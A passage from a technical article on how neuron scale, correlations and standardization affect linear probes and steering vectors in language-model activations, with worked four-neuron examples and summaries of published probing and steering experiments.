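Rescaling neurons one at a time cannot remove correlations. If B and C had a within-class correlation of 0.8, the difference of means on rescaled activations would be 81.2% accurate, worse than B alone at 84.1%, because B and C would share most of their noise and the direction would add the shared noise together. Fisher's discriminant would still reach 87.1%. It would give C a negative weight, half the size of B's in rescaled units, even though C's mean gap is positive.

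Sampling error can also reverse the raw direction. With 20 texts per class, the estimated gap between A's class means has the wrong sign in about one sample in six, and the raw direction then points roughly backwards along A's axis.

### Weights and shifts

A steering vector has to change with the units of the activations because it is a shift in them. If we record neuron A in units twenty times as large, its values and its mean gap become twenty times smaller, and adding Δ still moves the average activations for texts without the concept to the average for texts with it. A probe's score should not depend on the units, so its weight on A would have to grow twentyfold to keep the score the same. The entries of Δ are therefore unreliable as probe weights, since the entry for A shrinks when the weight needs to grow.

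As a shift, Δ is not especially extreme for A. It moves A by 0.3 of its standard deviation and B by 2.

However, scale matters again if the researcher fixes the length of the vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes additive steering as adding a vector of length 1 multiplied by a chosen strength. A vector of length 1 along Δ moves B by only 0.16, since A takes up most of the length. If we drop A from the vector and keep the same length, B moves by 0.71, more than four times as far. Comparing steering vectors at equal length therefore penalizes those with a large entry on a neuron that has little effect on the model.

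### Mass-mean probing

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave a geometric argument for the raw direction. Suppose a model represents truth as a shift along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. The unrelated feature has the same average among true and false statements, so it cancels out of the difference of means, which points along the truth direction. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction, which reduces the effect of variation in the unrelated feature on the score. The tilted direction classifies better, but moving activations along it would also change the unrelated feature.

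The argument assumes that the other feature is unrelated to the labels. If true statements in the dataset tend to be shorter, the difference of means includes the effect of length.

Marks and Tegmark call a classifier with weights Δ a mass-mean probe. For test data from the same distribution as the training data, they multiply Δ by the inverse covariance matrix, which gives Fisher's discriminant. They describe this correction as whitening the activations, so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated, and then projecting onto the mean gap. On other datasets, where the training covariance may not apply, they use Δ without the correction.

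"The Geometry of Truth" describes probes trained on simple true or false statements, such as which city is in which country, using the residual stream of LLaMA-2 models at the end of each statement. On unseen datasets, the raw mass-mean probe was less accurate than logistic regression in the 7-billion-parameter model but about as accurate in the 13- and 70-billion ones. In the two larger models, all the methods trained on number comparisons scored above 95% on Spanish–English word translations. High-variance neurons clearly did not ruin the raw direction here, but the statements followed fixed templates, which left little unrelated variation for such neurons to pick up.

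For the steering test, the model had to say whether a translation was true or false, while Marks and Tegmark shifted its activations at the end of the statement. An effect of 0 means that the answers did not change, and an effect of 1 means that the model treated false statements like true ones, or the reverse. Averaged over the four training sets of true and false statements and both directions of change, the effects were:

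| Model | Logistic regression | Mass-mean |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The difference is large in the smaller model and slight in the larger one. Some of it may come from the size of the edits, which was also a problem in Antverg and Belinkov's interventions. Marks and Tegmark chose each step to raise the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. For a direction at an angle θ to Δ, that step has length |Δ|cos θ, so the mass-mean step is always the longest. In the four-neuron example, the mass-mean step would have length 6.16, and the step along Fisher's discriminant would have length 0.47.

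Another of their results suggests that a direction can change a model's answers about truth without representing truth, which makes successful steering hard to interpret. They computed a mass-mean direction from ordinary text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. It was an unreliable probe for truth, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it had steering effects of 0.70 and 0.54, compared with 0.05 and 0.08 for logistic regression on the same text. They suggest that this is because true translations are also far more probable than false ones (the correlation is 0.95).

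The raw direction, Δ, can also be used to erase a concept. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues which implies that a projection that deletes one direction blocks every linear probe only if that direction is Δ. In the example, deleting Δ reduces the best linear probe's accuracy to 50%. Deleting Fisher's direction instead leaves a retrained probe 87.0% accurate, because that direction lies mostly along the nearly silent neuron D. But deleting Δ also removes 94% of the four neurons' within-class variance, nearly all of it from neuron A.

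### Activation patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, drew a similar distinction for brain recordings between filters and activation patterns. A classifier's weights are a filter that extracts a signal from many recording channels, while an activation pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. Neuroscientists often read the filter as if it were the pattern, and Haufe and colleagues warn that this mistake could lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong place.

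In one of their examples, two classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5 in the first channel and identical means in the second. The channels have within-class variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. Fisher's discriminant is proportional to (1, 2), so the second channel gets twice the weight even though it carries no information about the class on its own. It helps by cancelling noise in the first channel. With equally common classes, accuracy rises from 93% with the first channel alone to 99% with both. The second channel's weight is larger partly because that channel varies less. When each weight is multiplied by its channel's overall standard deviation, the second channel contributes 43% as much as the first.

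Haufe and colleagues propose converting the filter into a pattern. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, apply the conversion to Fisher's discriminant. It multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of all the data, which is W + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ when a share p of the examples have the concept. With w = W⁻¹Δ, the result is

(W + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ) W⁻¹Δ = (1 + p(1 − p) ΔᵀW⁻¹Δ) Δ.

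The bracket on the right is a number, so the pattern is a multiple of Δ. For the two channels, the pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which is correct. For the four neurons, it is proportional to the raw mean gaps, so it again depends on each neuron's scale.

| Neuron | Fisher weight | Activation pattern | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.015 | 13.65 | 0.20 |
| B | 4 | 2.28 | 0.94 |
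| C | 1 | 2.28 | 0.60 |
| D | 10 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between a neuron and the probe's score. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives a correlation, which does not depend on scale. In the example, the correlations follow the effect sizes, and Haufe and colleagues' uninformative channel still has a correlation of zero. The correlation is therefore safer than the covariance for choosing neurons.

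On a penalized probe, the raw pattern can weight high-variance neurons even more heavily than the mean gap does. For ridge regression with equal classes, the equation for the weights gives a pattern of Δ/4 − λw. At λ = 10, A's entry is 1.47 and B's is 0.022. The ratio of these entries is 67, whereas the ratio of the mean gaps is 6.

Comparing raw entries makes sense for channels that record the same physical quantity. Residual coordinates are less comparable because the next layer may scale equal shifts differently. If A had a normalization weight of 0.004, like the coordinate mentioned earlier, and B had a weight of 1, a shift of 6 in A would count for less in the next layer than a shift of 0.03 in B.

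### Shuffling within classes

Neuroscientists sometimes study correlations between neurons by shuffling each neuron's values separately across the examples within each class. This preserves each neuron's mean and variance in each class but removes the within-class correlations between neurons. A regression on the shuffled data might then recover the difference-of-means direction, because no correlated noise remains for the probe to cancel.

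That holds only if all neurons have the same within-class variance. Shuffling turns W into a diagonal matrix with entries σ², so the regression weights are proportional to Δ/σ². Neurons that carry the concept remain correlated over the whole dataset because their means all differ between the classes, but this changes only the overall size of the weights. A Gaussian naive Bayes classifier with equal variances in the two classes gives the same direction. As *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017) explains, naive Bayes ignores correlations by using only the diagonal of the covariance matrix.

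The four neurons are already independent within each class, so shuffling has no effect, and the regression returns their Fisher weights, whose cosine with Δ is 0.08. Shuffling does help in Haufe and colleagues' example, where the uninformative channel's weight falls to zero. Shuffling thus removes weights that only cancel noise, but it doesn't correct for differences in scale among neurons. If the researcher divides each neuron by its σ before shuffling, the regression recovers the difference of means, but in the rescaled units.

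### Between Fisher's discriminant and the mean gap

Marks and Tegmark compared two fixed directions in their steering experiments. Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of ridge directions, (W + λI)⁻¹Δ, ranging from those with small λ to the mean gap Δ itself. They expressed λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per neuron.

In the four-neuron example, τ is about 100, almost entirely because of A, and the direction at λ = τ is only 58% accurate. In a real layer with 4,000 neurons, A would add only 0.1 to τ, so if the other neurons had variances near 1, λ = τ would still cut A's weight sharply relative to theirs.

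The experiments used the residual stream of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B at the last token of each text, a little before the middle layer. The concepts were truthfulness, from the TruthfulQA question set, and positive sentiment in Yelp reviews. The experiments compared the directions' steering effects at strengths that changed the model's predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. This removes much of the advantage a direction can get from a longer step.

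In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean gap. Steering was strongest much closer to the mean gap, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. The table gives steering effects relative to the mean gap, so 1 means equally strong. The "best λ" columns use a value chosen on half of the held-out data and tested on the other half. In the main runs, the texts used for the probe differed somewhat from those used for steering. In a second set of runs, the texts matched.

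| Concept, model | λ = τ, main | λ = τ, matched | Best λ, main | Best λ, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

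For truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, a direction close to the best probe steers at most 29% as strongly as the mean gap, even when the side effect is held equal. This is better evidence for the raw direction than the earlier comparison. For sentiment, a direction between the two ends did best in the main runs, but with matched texts its advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The matched values for truthfulness in Gemma are high because the mean gap had a weaker effect, which fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when the instruction before the question was removed.

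The best direction for steering was closer to the mean gap than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early LLaMA layer where the mean gap did not steer truthfulness at all.

The difference was smaller for a third concept, answering "I don't know" to trivia questions. Sadeghi and Becker looked at questions where the model's wrong answers were inconsistent. Steering with the mean gap raised the share of abstentions by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, while steering with the probe's direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18.

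Sadeghi and Becker compute their probes from a formula, and trained logistic probes could behave differently, particularly with few examples. They cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, as finding that a trained probe and the mean difference can detect concepts equally well but differ when used to intervene.

They also copied directions from one model to another through a linear map between the two activation spaces. This tests the difference between weights and shifts, because a shift goes through the map itself, while a probe's weights have to go through the transpose of the reverse map, just as a weight shrinks when a neuron's activations grow. For steering with the mean gap, the rule for shifts worked better in all 12 pairs of model and concept. Probes carried into Gemma kept at most 17% of their above-chance AUROC under the rule for shifts, compared with 86% to 91% under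 the rule for weights, which is the correct one for probes.

### Gemma's mean gap

Gemma is the closest real case to neuron A. Its mean gap barely detects either concept, with an AUROC of 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment, while its best probes reach 0.968 and 0.978. If the scores are normally distributed, the truthfulness figures correspond to effect sizes of 0.34 and 2.6, compared with 0.32 and 2.26 in the example. Gemma's activations are also far larger than LLaMA's, with an average within-class variance per neuron of 4,000 to 7,000 against about 0.01. A uniform difference in scale would not affect detection, so the mean gap must lie largely along directions in which activations vary a lot within each class.

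Gemma's mean gap does steer the model, but Sadeghi and Becker conclude that a large, noisy part of it contributes to neither detection nor steering. They predicted each direction's steering effect by assuming that only its component along the mean gap counts. This worked well for truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, but in Gemma the predicted effect at λ = 10τ was 0.53 and the measured effect was 1.07. A direction that had lost much of the mean gap steered slightly better than the full gap.

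After mapping, the difference-of-means directions for sentiment from LLaMA and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own direction, but they steered Gemma 72% and 70% as strongly as that direction did. Their effect is therefore very unlikely to have come from the components that make up most of Gemma's vector.

A few high-variance neurons with small normalization weights would produce this behaviour, and so would a high-variance direction spread over thousands of neurons. The published figures are not enough to distinguish the two. In either case, a researcher who sorted the entries of Gemma's mean gap by size could get a list of neurons that have little to do with truthfulness, even though the steering vector works.

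### Attempts to reduce the influence of outliers

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) scales each sample's difference vector to length 1 before averaging, so that a few outlier examples with very large vectors cannot dominate the mean. In Gemma 3 27B, this improved steering on 12 of 20 concepts, by up to 6.54 points, and never worsened it by more than one point. The benefit grew with the spread of the vectors' lengths (r = 0.65), but this relation did not hold in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.3 70B, where the lengths vary less.

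This scaling divides all of a sample's entries by the same number, so it does not put neurons on a common scale. It may still reduce the influence of a neuron like A, because samples in which A is extreme count for less. It should help most with neurons whose activations are very large on a few inputs and ordinary on the rest.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* plants a known nuisance direction in the data and measures the cosine between that direction and the resulting steering vector. This check could be adapted to single neurons. The axes of high-variance neurons are already known, so nothing needs to be planted. Reporting the largest few squared entries of a unit-length mean gap would show whether a few neurons dominate it, as in the example, where A accounts for 95% of the total.

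Steering with only part of the mean gap can also work. In their domain experiments, Antverg and colleagues shifted only the top-ranked neurons. Shifting fewer than 50 of the 768 neurons worked best for the move from airline to film reviews, and the gains levelled off at about 100 for the move from restaurant to service reviews. But ranking by mean gap keeps the high-variance neurons and drops the others, whereas testing whether the high-variance neurons are needed would require dropping them and keeping the rest.

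The opposite edit would set the vector's entries for the highest-variance neurons to zero, then compare the edited vector with the full one at strengths that have the same side effect on neutral text. In Gemma, if those neurons make up the inactive component, detection should improve sharply and steering should stay about as strong. If steering becomes much weaker instead, the model uses those neurons.

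## What standardizing each dimension corrects and distorts

Standardization replaces each neuron's activation h with z = (h − m)/s, where m and s are the neuron's mean and standard deviation in the training data. As with any rescaling, a linear probe can still compute the same scores, so classes that were linearly separable remain so. The intercept absorbs the change in means. An unpenalized probe with a unique solution makes the same predictions with or without standardization.

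A penalized probe does change. An L1 penalty admits neurons in the order of their covariance with the labels, and the covariance of z with y is

cov(h, y)/s = corr(h, y) · sd(y).

The standard deviation of the labels is the same for every neuron, so after standardization the penalty compares neurons by their correlation with the labels. In the four-neuron example, the correlations are 0.71 for B, 0.45 for C, 0.15 for A and 0.05 for D, which is the same order as the effect sizes.

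Standardization is also equivalent to keeping the raw activations and giving each neuron its own penalty. It multiplies the L1 penalty by s and, as Larsson and Wallin show, the L2 penalty by s². For a single neuron with an L2 penalty, the shrinkage factor v/(v + λ) becomes v/(v + λv), or 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 10, every neuron in the example keeps 9.1% of its weight, whereas on raw activations A kept 97.6% and B 4.8%.

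Standardizing still involves an assumption about the neurons. In the Bayesian reading of the L2 penalty, using raw activations assumes that a neuron with a larger scale probably matters more, while using standardized activations assumes that all neurons are equally likely to matter. The second assumption seems more sensible when nothing is known about the neurons, but it also fails in ways that depend on how the researcher measures scale.

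### Total or within-class deviation

The scale s is usually the standard deviation over all the data, which increases with the gap between the classes. A neuron that separates the classes well therefore has a larger s and loses some of its advantage. With classes of equal size, its entry threshold under an L1 penalty is (d/4)/√(1 + d²/4), where d is the effect size. If we divide by the within-class standard deviation σ instead, the threshold is d/4.

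Both formulas rank single neurons in the same order, but the total deviation leaves very good neurons almost tied. Neurons with effect sizes of 5 and 10 have thresholds of 0.46 and 0.49 with the total deviation, and 1.25 and 2.5 with the within-class deviation. Sampling noise can therefore reverse their order more easily with the total deviation. The choice hardly matters for a rare concept, because few examples lie in the shifted class. If only 1% of texts had the concept, B's total deviation would be 0.51 and its within-class deviation 0.50.

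The choice of scaling also affects the probe's accuracy under a very strong L2 penalty. In the example, accuracy is 56% on raw activations, 86.4% after division by the total deviation and 87.1% after division by the within-class deviation. Within-class scaling is less practical because it needs the labels. A researcher who probes for a hundred concepts needs a hundred scalers and must fit each one without the test labels.

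### Extreme tokens and robust scaling

Rare, enormous values inflate the standard deviation, as with the massive activations that some neurons have on first tokens. Suppose neuron B jumps to 1,000 on one token in every thousand, equally often in both classes. Its other values are as informative as before, but its standard deviation rises from 0.71 to 31.6. This lowers its entry threshold from 0.354 to 0.008, so the best neuron in the example would become the last to enter.

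Extreme tokens affect other measures of spread differently. Larsson and Wallin list several common ones, including the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) and the mean absolute deviation. The table shows B's scale under each measure and B's rank among the single-neuron thresholds when the extreme tokens are present.

| Divide by | B's scale without extreme tokens | With them | B's place among the four |
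|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 31.6 | 4th |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.58 | 2.04 | 2nd |
| Interquartile range | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1st |
| Range over 1,000 tokens | about 4 | about 1,000 | 4th |

Dividing by the interquartile range lets B enter the probe, but B's weight stays small because the values of 1,000 are still in the data. Any sizeable weight on B would produce huge errors on those tokens. Under squared loss, they reduce B's unpenalized weight from 0.5 to 0.00025 whatever scale we divide by, and logistic loss also keeps it close to zero. To recover the information in B's ordinary values, the researcher has to leave out the extreme tokens or clip the activations at some limit.

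Robust scaling, which divides by the interquartile range, also fails on neurons that rarely fire. If an MLP neuron is exactly zero on more than three quarters of tokens, its interquartile range is zero and the division is undefined. Current models use smooth nonlinearities, so an inactive neuron usually has small non-zero values, which may be worse. For instance, a neuron that stays between −0.01 and 0.01 on 90% of tokens and reaches 1 on the rest has an interquartile range of about 0.011. After robust scaling, its active value is about 90 units above its inactive values, compared with about 3 after standardization. An L1 probe would then strongly favour the neuron because of its scale.

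Scaling each whole activation vector to length 1 is also called normalization, but it differs from standardizing each dimension. It divides every neuron's activation on a given token by the same number, so A still has by far the largest spread. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that scaling vectors to length 1 causes almost no loss in probe accuracy, and that probes given only the vector's length perform close to chance. These results suggest that length carries little information about the concepts tested, but they do not measure the effect of differences in scale between neurons.

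### The data behind the mean and standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation also depend on which tokens are sampled. B's extreme values are so rare that a random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing none. B's estimated standard deviation is about 0.7 in such a sample and about 32 in a sample with one extreme token, so two researchers following the same procedure could get estimates that differ by a factor of 45.

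A scaler's statistics can also come from a different dataset. *LLM Microscope* (2025), which describes classifiers that predict whether a model's answer is correct, took each dimension's mean and variance from separate subsets of the same question sets, TriviaQA and MMLU. This prevents information from leaking between examples and keeps the distributions similar. Statistics from unrelated text would be riskier because a neuron that distinguishes languages, for example, might vary a lot across web text but little in an English dataset. If B's standard deviation over general text were 5, its threshold in the example would be 0.05, below A's 0.074. However, general statistics give every concept's probe the same units.

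Normalizing activations within groups of texts can change a probe considerably. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) studies probes trained without labels, which can learn any prominent difference between texts. It compares normalizing over the whole dataset with normalizing within clusters of similar activations, mainly in Mistral-7B. On deliberately modified prompts, normalizing within clusters was consistently more accurate at the layers tested. Subtracting each group's mean removes differences between groups, which helps when the groups reflect something irrelevant. If the clusters matched the concept being probed, it would remove the difference in means between texts with and without that concept.

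Researchers generally fit the scaler on training data and apply it unchanged to test data. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), a paper on detecting misaligned reasoning in models that reason in hidden states instead of text, keeps the original scaler when it applies a probe to a new dataset. Refitting the scaler on the new data can greatly reduce accuracy if the classes are less balanced there. A probe trained on B alone with equal classes puts its boundary halfway between the class means. If 90% of the test examples have the concept, refitting the scaler on them moves the boundary most of the way to the positive mean, and accuracy falls from 84% to 62%. In cross-validation, each training fold needs its own scaler for the same reason it needs its own probe.

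### Nearly constant neurons

After standardization, neuron D varies as much as A does. This helps if D's tiny variations carry information, but they may be mostly numerical noise. In bfloat16, a common number format for running language models, neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart. A neuron with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.01 would take only a handful of distinct values, and standardization would magnify the rounding errors along with any signal.

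Statisticians met this problem earlier in gene expression data. In *Diagnosis of multiple cancer types by shrunken centroids of gene expression*, Tibshirani, Hastie and colleagues (2002) classified childhood tumours from the activity of 2,308 genes in 63 training samples. They scored each gene by dividing the difference between a class mean and the overall mean by s + s₀, with a correction for class size, where s is the gene's within-class standard deviation and s₀ is the median of s over all genes. They added s₀ because a gene with low activity can otherwise get a large score by chance. They then soft-thresholded the scores, as an L1 penalty does to covariances, which left 43 genes. Using these genes, they classified all 20 test tumours correctly.

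In the example, the median within-class deviation is 0.75. The table shows how the constant affects the four neurons and an invented neuron E, which is as quiet as D but as informative as B.

| Neuron | σ | Δ/σ | Δ/(σ + 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| E | 0.01 | 2 | 0.03 |

For neurons much noisier than the median, the score is close to the effect size. For much quieter ones, it is close to the mean gap divided by 0.75, so scale matters again. The constant removes D, but it also puts E far below A. This trade is reasonable with genes, since weak activity is hard to measure. It is less reasonable with a neural network, because activations have no measurement error apart from rounding, and later layers can amplify a small signal with large weights. A smaller constant, matched to the size of rounding errors,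 would exclude fewer informative neurons.

Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, used cosine similarities between word vectors to predict human judgements of word similarity and to solve analogies. Standardization generally helped, but performance dropped suddenly in RoBERTa's last two layers. They suggest that the variance in those layers is so low that standardization amplifies noise. Uniformly low variance cannot fully explain the drop, because multiplying every neuron by the same number leaves cosine similarity unchanged. The drop must come from neurons whose scale rose relative to the others, which would fit a group of low-variance, uninformative neurons.

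### Correlations that remain

Standardization equalizes the neurons' variances but doesn't change their correlations. If we ignore correlations, the best neurons to choose are those with the largest effect sizes. *Feature selection in omics prediction problems using cat scores* (2009) cites this result for two classes, using t-scores, which rank neurons in the same order as effect sizes. When neurons are correlated, the best group can differ from the set of individually best neurons, and even after standardization an L1 probe chooses almost arbitrarily among nearly interchangeable neurons. Tibshirani and colleagues advised searching for other genes that correlate with those on a short list, and the same advice suits lists of neurons.

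A layer can still have a direction of very high variance after every neuron is scaled to variance 1. Suppose 1,000 standardized neurons each have a correlation of 0.1 with all the others. The direction that weights them equally has a variance of 1 + 999 × 0.1, or 100.9, while every direction perpendicular to it has a variance of 0.9. An L2 penalty would therefore shrink the probe far less along the shared direction than along the others. Standardization removes the advantage a single neuron gets from high variance, but many weakly correlated neurons can still have a similar advantage as a group.

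Sajjad and colleagues found some evidence that the two problems are separate. They compared standardization with all-but-the-top, which subtracts the mean and removes the few directions of highest variance. Combining the two methods gave the best results on the word similarity and analogy tasks, especially in the higher layers. But on six sentence classification tasks, also removing those directions was not consistently better than standardization alone.

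Full whitening, which Marks and Tegmark used for their probes, would also remove the correlations between neurons. But each whitened coordinate is generally a mixture of all the neurons, so selecting coordinates would no longer pick out individual neurons.

### Neurons that rarely fire

Standardization helps a rarely active neuron less than one might expect. An MLP neuron that is silent on most inputs behaves much like the 0-or-1 features that Larsson and Wallin analyse. Let q be the share of inputs on which the neuron fires, and let β be its effect, meaning the change in the target when it switches on. The neuron's covariance with the target is βq(1 − q). Ignoring noise and correlations with other neurons, the lasso selects it after division by a scale s when

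|β| · q(1 − q)/s > λ.

Without scaling, s = 1, and the effect a neuron needs to be selected is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)). A neuron active on 1% of inputs then needs about 25 times the effect of one active on half of them (0.25/0.0099 ≈ 25.3). Standardization divides each activation by s = √(q(1 − q)), which reduces this ratio to its square root, about 5.

These ratios can exclude a neuron completely. Suppose the penalty lets the probe select a neuron active on half of all texts only if the concept is at least 10 percentage points more common when the neuron fires than when it doesn't. A neuron active on 1% of texts would then need a difference of 50 points after standardization, and 253 points without scaling, which is impossible. If half the texts have the concept and the rarer neuron fires only on texts that have it, the actual difference is 50.5 points, barely enough for selection after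 standardization. Its correlation with the labels is only 0.10, which is lower than A's.

Whether this counts as a distortion depends on the purpose of the probe. The neuron is less useful than A for classifying balanced data, because it fires on only 1% of texts and using it alone gives 51% accuracy. But a neuron that fires only with the concept may be more interesting to someone trying to understand the model. The disadvantage also depends on how common the concept is. If the concept appeared in 1% of texts and the neuron fired on exactly those, the correlation between them would be 1.

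Larsson and Wallin consider dividing by the variance q(1 − q) instead of the standard deviation. The firing rate then cancels from the condition, so neurons with the same effect enter together. But dividing a rarely active neuron's activation by its very small variance magnifies its chance covariance with the target, which makes selection noisier. The table uses Larsson and Wallin's formula for the probability of selection, with the penalty set so that an irrelevant neuron active on half of inputs has a 0.006% chance of entering.

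| Divide by | Effect needed at q = 1%, relative to q = 50% | Chance of selecting an irrelevant neuron with q = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 times | practically zero |
| Standard deviation | 5 times | 0.006% |
| Variance | the same | 43% |

With 10,000 irrelevant neurons that fire this rarely, a probe would select about 4,300 of them under variance scaling and about one under standardization. Larsson and Wallin also prove that as q, the share of observations where a binary feature is 1, approaches 0 or 1, the probability that a lasso with variance scaling selects the feature approaches 1, whatever the feature's effect. Their simulations had 500 observations and 1,000 binary features, 20 of which affected the target equally. Without scaling, the lasso always gave a coefficient of zero to the relevant feature that was 1 on 99% of observations. Stronger scaling restored the coefficients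 of unbalanced features but made them vary more between runs.

Since the best compromise depends on the amount of noise, they suggest dividing by (q(1 − q))^δ and tuning δ, for example by cross-validation. Setting δ to ½ gives standardization, and setting it to 1 gives variance scaling. Tuning δ this way optimizes prediction, so the probe may still leave out a rare neuron that is interesting for other reasons.

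The best scaling also depends on the penalty. With an L2 penalty, standardization already makes the shrinkage independent of the firing rate. For the elastic net, Larsson and Wallin show that no scaling of this kind corrects both the L1 and L2 penalties at once. They propose leaving the features unscaled and multiplying each feature's two penalties by q(1 − q). This matters for neuron rankings because the most common weight-based ranking uses an elastic net.

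### Recording after the normalization layer

A researcher can use the scales the model learned instead of estimating them from data. OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes an example from Bird-MAE, a model of birdsong. Most neurons in its residual stream stay between −10 and 10, but neuron 296 of 1,024 ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625 in one layer. It became large after the first MLP and stayed large. The layers that take the stream as input hardly respond to this neuron, because each starts with a normalization layer whose learned weight for it is close to zero. The group was training sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into sparse features, and about 80% of those features never became active. The group solved the problem by recording the activations after the normalization layer.

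Recording a probe's inputs after normalization preserves more of the model's own weighting of neurons than standardization does. Standardization would give neuron 296 the same variance as every other neuron, even though that neuron has very little effect on the next layer. But neurons still differ in scale after normalization, so an L1 or L2 penalty still favours some of them.

Normalization also makes the other neurons' values depend on the outlier. It divides each vector by the spread of its own coordinates, which in Bird-MAE comes almost entirely from neuron 296. As that neuron moves from 2,550 to 4,625, the divisor rises from about 80 to about 145, so the values of all the other neurons shrink by almost half. A probe could therefore read some information about neuron 296 from the other neurons, even with neuron 296 itself suppressed.

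### Converting back to raw units

A researcher who trains a probe on standardized activations often needs to convert it to raw units, for instance to run it inside the model. If the probe's weight on z is u, then uz = (u/s)h − um/s. The raw weight is therefore u/s, and the −um/s terms are added to the intercept.

Moving z by one unit moves h by s units, so we must multiply a difference of means computed on standardized activations by s before adding it to the residual stream. Dividing by s, as we would to convert a probe's weights, gives a very different vector.

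| Neuron | Mean gap in z | Correct shift (times s) | Wrong shift (divided by s) | Wrong shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 6 | 0.015 | 0.0007 |
| B | 1.41 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
| C | 0.89 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.001 | 9.98 | 996 |

The wrong vector moves D almost 1,000 standard deviations from its mean and barely moves A. Its cosine with the correct shift is 0.05. Forgetting to convert at all is a milder error, with a cosine of 0.39, but it still moves D by 10 standard deviations. If such a vector turned the model's output into nonsense, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the concept has no useful steering direction.

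The opposite mistake, multiplying a probe's weights by s, can go unnoticed in a steering experiment. In the example, it changes an unpenalized probe's weights on z to 6.1, 2.0, 1.3 and 0.001. The resulting probe is poor, with 56% accuracy, but its weights have a cosine of 0.99 with the mean gap, so they would steer almost as the mean gap does. This is because multiplying a weight on z by s is the same as multiplying the raw weight by the neuron's variance. When neurons are nearly uncorrelated, that approximates the conversion from filter to activation pattern proposed by Haufe and colleagues. The approximation would fail if the neurons were strongly correlated.

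In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) avoided the conversion by separating selection from steering. They chose neurons with XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees, and then added the raw mean gap, which is already in the right units, for those neurons only. A tree splits each neuron's values at a threshold, and rescaling the neuron just moves the threshold, so its scale should have little effect on whether the method selects it. They steered only a subset because steering all neurons in a layer often produced gibberish in preliminary tests on Qwen and Llama models.

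### Fits with and without standardization

A preliminary experiment by Sajjad and colleagues comes closest to directly testing how standardization changes which neurons a probe selects. They trained a linear classifier with an elastic net to predict parts of speech from all of a model's layers together, using BERT and XLNet, and counted how many of the top neurons came from each layer with raw and with standardized activations. BERT's last layer contributed the fewest top neurons with raw activations but was among the largest contributors after standardization. XLNet's embedding layer went from contributing none to contributing the most, while the next layer lost its dominant position.

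These shifts show that standardization can change the result substantially, at least when neurons from several layers compete. But the comparison covers only layers, so it doesn't show which individual neurons were on both lists or how large their variances were. A brief search found no other experiment that fitted the same probe with and without standardization and compared the selected neurons.

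The experiment also does not establish whether the penalty led the classifier to rely on different neurons or whether the classifier relied on similar ones whose weights were now in different units. Multiplying each of the raw classifier's weights by its neuron's standard deviation would help to distinguish these explanations, because both lists would then measure contributions, without another fit. If the layers contributed in similar proportions in both lists, the change of units would be the main cause.

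More studies have compared accuracy with and without standardization, and their results differ. *LLM Microscope* reports virtually identical performance. Sajjad and colleagues found large gains on some sentence tasks. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, accuracy with XLNet's last layer rose from 66.6% to 82.2%. On SST, a sentiment task, the differences stayed within about one percentage point. Standardization adds no information, so any gain must come from the way the classifier trains. Sajjad and colleagues used a recurrent network trained by gradient descent, which is probably more sensitive to scale than a linear probe that has converged.

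Two probes can be equally accurate and still produce different lists of neurons. In the four-neuron example, standardization doesn't change an unpenalized probe's predictions, but it moves D from first to last when we rank the neurons by weight. The finding in *LLM Microscope* is therefore encouraging for detecting wrong answers, but it gives little reason to trust a probe's list of the neurons involved.

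### Practice in 2025 and 2026

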